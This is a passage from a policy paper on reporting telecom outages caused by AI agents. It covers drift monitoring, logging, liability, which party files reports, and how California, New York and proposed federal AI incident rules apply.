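Logs help only if someone knows to look at them. The ITU's January 2026 recommendation, Q.4081, guides operators in finding problems in an AI model before customers report them. The ITU's *Methods and metrics for monitoring machine learning/artificial intelligence in future networks* (2026) describes monitoring as continuously observing the system in live use, then maintaining it if its performance declines. According to CADE, operators would also track the computing resources the system uses.

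ITU (2026) names data drift and concept drift as two causes of decline in a model's performance. In data drift, the model's inputs change, perhaps because new housing brings more evening video traffic. In concept drift, the right response to the same inputs changes. For example, a new building might block a signal, so an antenna setting that used to work well for a certain traffic pattern now works badly.

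One common measure of data drift is the population stability index, which compares the shares of each type of input in the training data and in live use:

Index = sum of (live share − training share) × ln(live share ÷ training share)

Suppose video made up 10% of traffic in the training data but now makes up 30%, while all other traffic has fallen from 90% to 70%. The index is 0.2 × ln(3) + (−0.2) × ln(0.778), or about 0.27. Analysts often treat anything above 0.25 as a large change.

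The index would not detect the new building, because the traffic has not changed. To detect concept drift, the operator could compare the speed the controller predicts for each setting with the speed users get. In the slow degradation, if the controller predicted 100 megabits per second and users got 60, their speed would be 40% below the prediction.

Drift does not always harm users, so regulators should not require a report for every alarm. Operators could log each alarm and their response to it. If speeds fell enough to require a report, the log would show whether the operator had missed the warning or had no suitable monitor. Since Q.4081 is voluntary, a regulator would have to require this logging separately.

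### Cost, secrecy, security and liability

The seven fields would apply only to failures that operators must investigate anyway, and operators could enter "none" in many of them when a storm or cable cut caused the outage. They will still object to the extra work. CSET recommends exploring automated data collection, which would suit network agents well because their software can record each command as it happens. The main new task for operators would be finding out what happened inside a supplier's product, which is also what they most need to know for the repair.

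Investigators do not usually need a model's source code or internal parameters to establish what it did, so reports could leave these out if suppliers object to revealing trade secrets. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that an agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, could serve as a flight recorder because it has a view of everything the agent does. Suppliers could send confidential prompts or test results directly to the regulator without showing them to the operator.

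Security is a stronger objection, because an attacker could use the information in a log. SAFE's evidence list includes credentials. A telecom report should identify the account an agent used but never contain its password or secret key. Operators could also keep the full log and submit only the relevant part, so a theft from the regulator would expose less. Some risk would remain, so regulators should also wait until operators have fixed a weakness before publishing its details.

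Liability could discourage operators from answering honestly in incident reports, especially if customers' lawyers can obtain the answers. Aviation's reporting system protects people who report near misses, and telecom regulators could do the same, but that immunity would be harder to justify for a company that had disconnected 2 million people. A company might also report every mistake just to avoid penalties. Protection should cover honest near-miss reports, while operators remain responsible for reportable outages, concealed evidence and warnings they deliberately ignored.

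Regulators should also separate investigation from punishment where they can. CSET found that investigative boards in transport identify root causes and that regulators use the findings to improve safety. A telecom regulator could commission an independent review of any AI failure serious enough to justify the expense, much as Canada's regulator did for the Rogers outage.

### Who should file the report

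The operator should file the outage report, even if a supplier's agent caused the failure. Normally, only the operator can see how many of its customers lost service, and it already has a legal duty to report. Giving the main duty to the AI supplier could also delay reports through long arguments about whether AI caused the outage.

The supplier should have a separate duty to preserve evidence, answer the operator's questions and tell its other customers about a dangerous fault. It knows which networks use the same version, while the operator may be unable to find out. Where a regulator has no power over suppliers, it could require operators to put these duties in their contracts. That would work better if every operator asked for the same terms, because a small operator has little bargaining power.

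The company that developed the underlying model should normally help the supplier rather than file its own outage report. It may not know that its model runs in a telecom network. There may also be no outside developer, since a radio controller may use a small model that the supplier built itself. But if tests show that the underlying model caused the failure, its developer should warn other suppliers that use it, since some of them may sell agents to power companies or hospitals.

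In the long outage, the operator would file the first notice, Supplier A would provide the agent's log and list of customers, and Developer B would help compare the two model versions. The regulator would receive one coordinated account but should be able to question each company separately if their explanations differ.

### Incident laws in California and New York

Some US states have passed laws requiring developers of the most capable AI models to report incidents. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

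These laws are a poor substitute for outage reporting. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It also includes losing control of a model, if that causes death or injury. A bad but authorised routing change by an agent would probably meet neither test. Even if someone died because an emergency call failed, the developer could argue that it never lost control of the model.

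The laws also place their duties on model developers, so they would usually not cover a failure in a specialised radio controller. An operator would not become a frontier developer just by installing an agent. California's reports go to its emergency services office, which might have no reason to compare them with confidential outage reports filed with the FCC.

### The proposed federal disclosure standard

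A presidential order of December 2025 told the FCC to open a proceeding to consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The FCC must open it within 90 days after the Commerce Department publishes its evaluation of state AI laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The day after the president signed the order, FCC chair Brendan Carr said the agency would open the proceeding (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*).

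As of early December 2026, the FCC does not appear to have opened that proceeding or proposed any fields for the reports. Congress could also act. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would make large developers disclose catastrophic risks and would bar states for three years from enforcing laws on AI model development. Like the state laws, it would do little to explain an ordinary network outage.

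The FCC's authority over AI models is also in dispute. In a separate inquiry begun in September 2025, the agency suggested it might override state AI laws. Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* reports that the attorneys general objected because none of the laws was "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks".

That objection would not apply to the seven fields, because they concern how telecom networks fail. The FCC could propose adding them to its existing outage form without first settling whether it can regulate AI developers.
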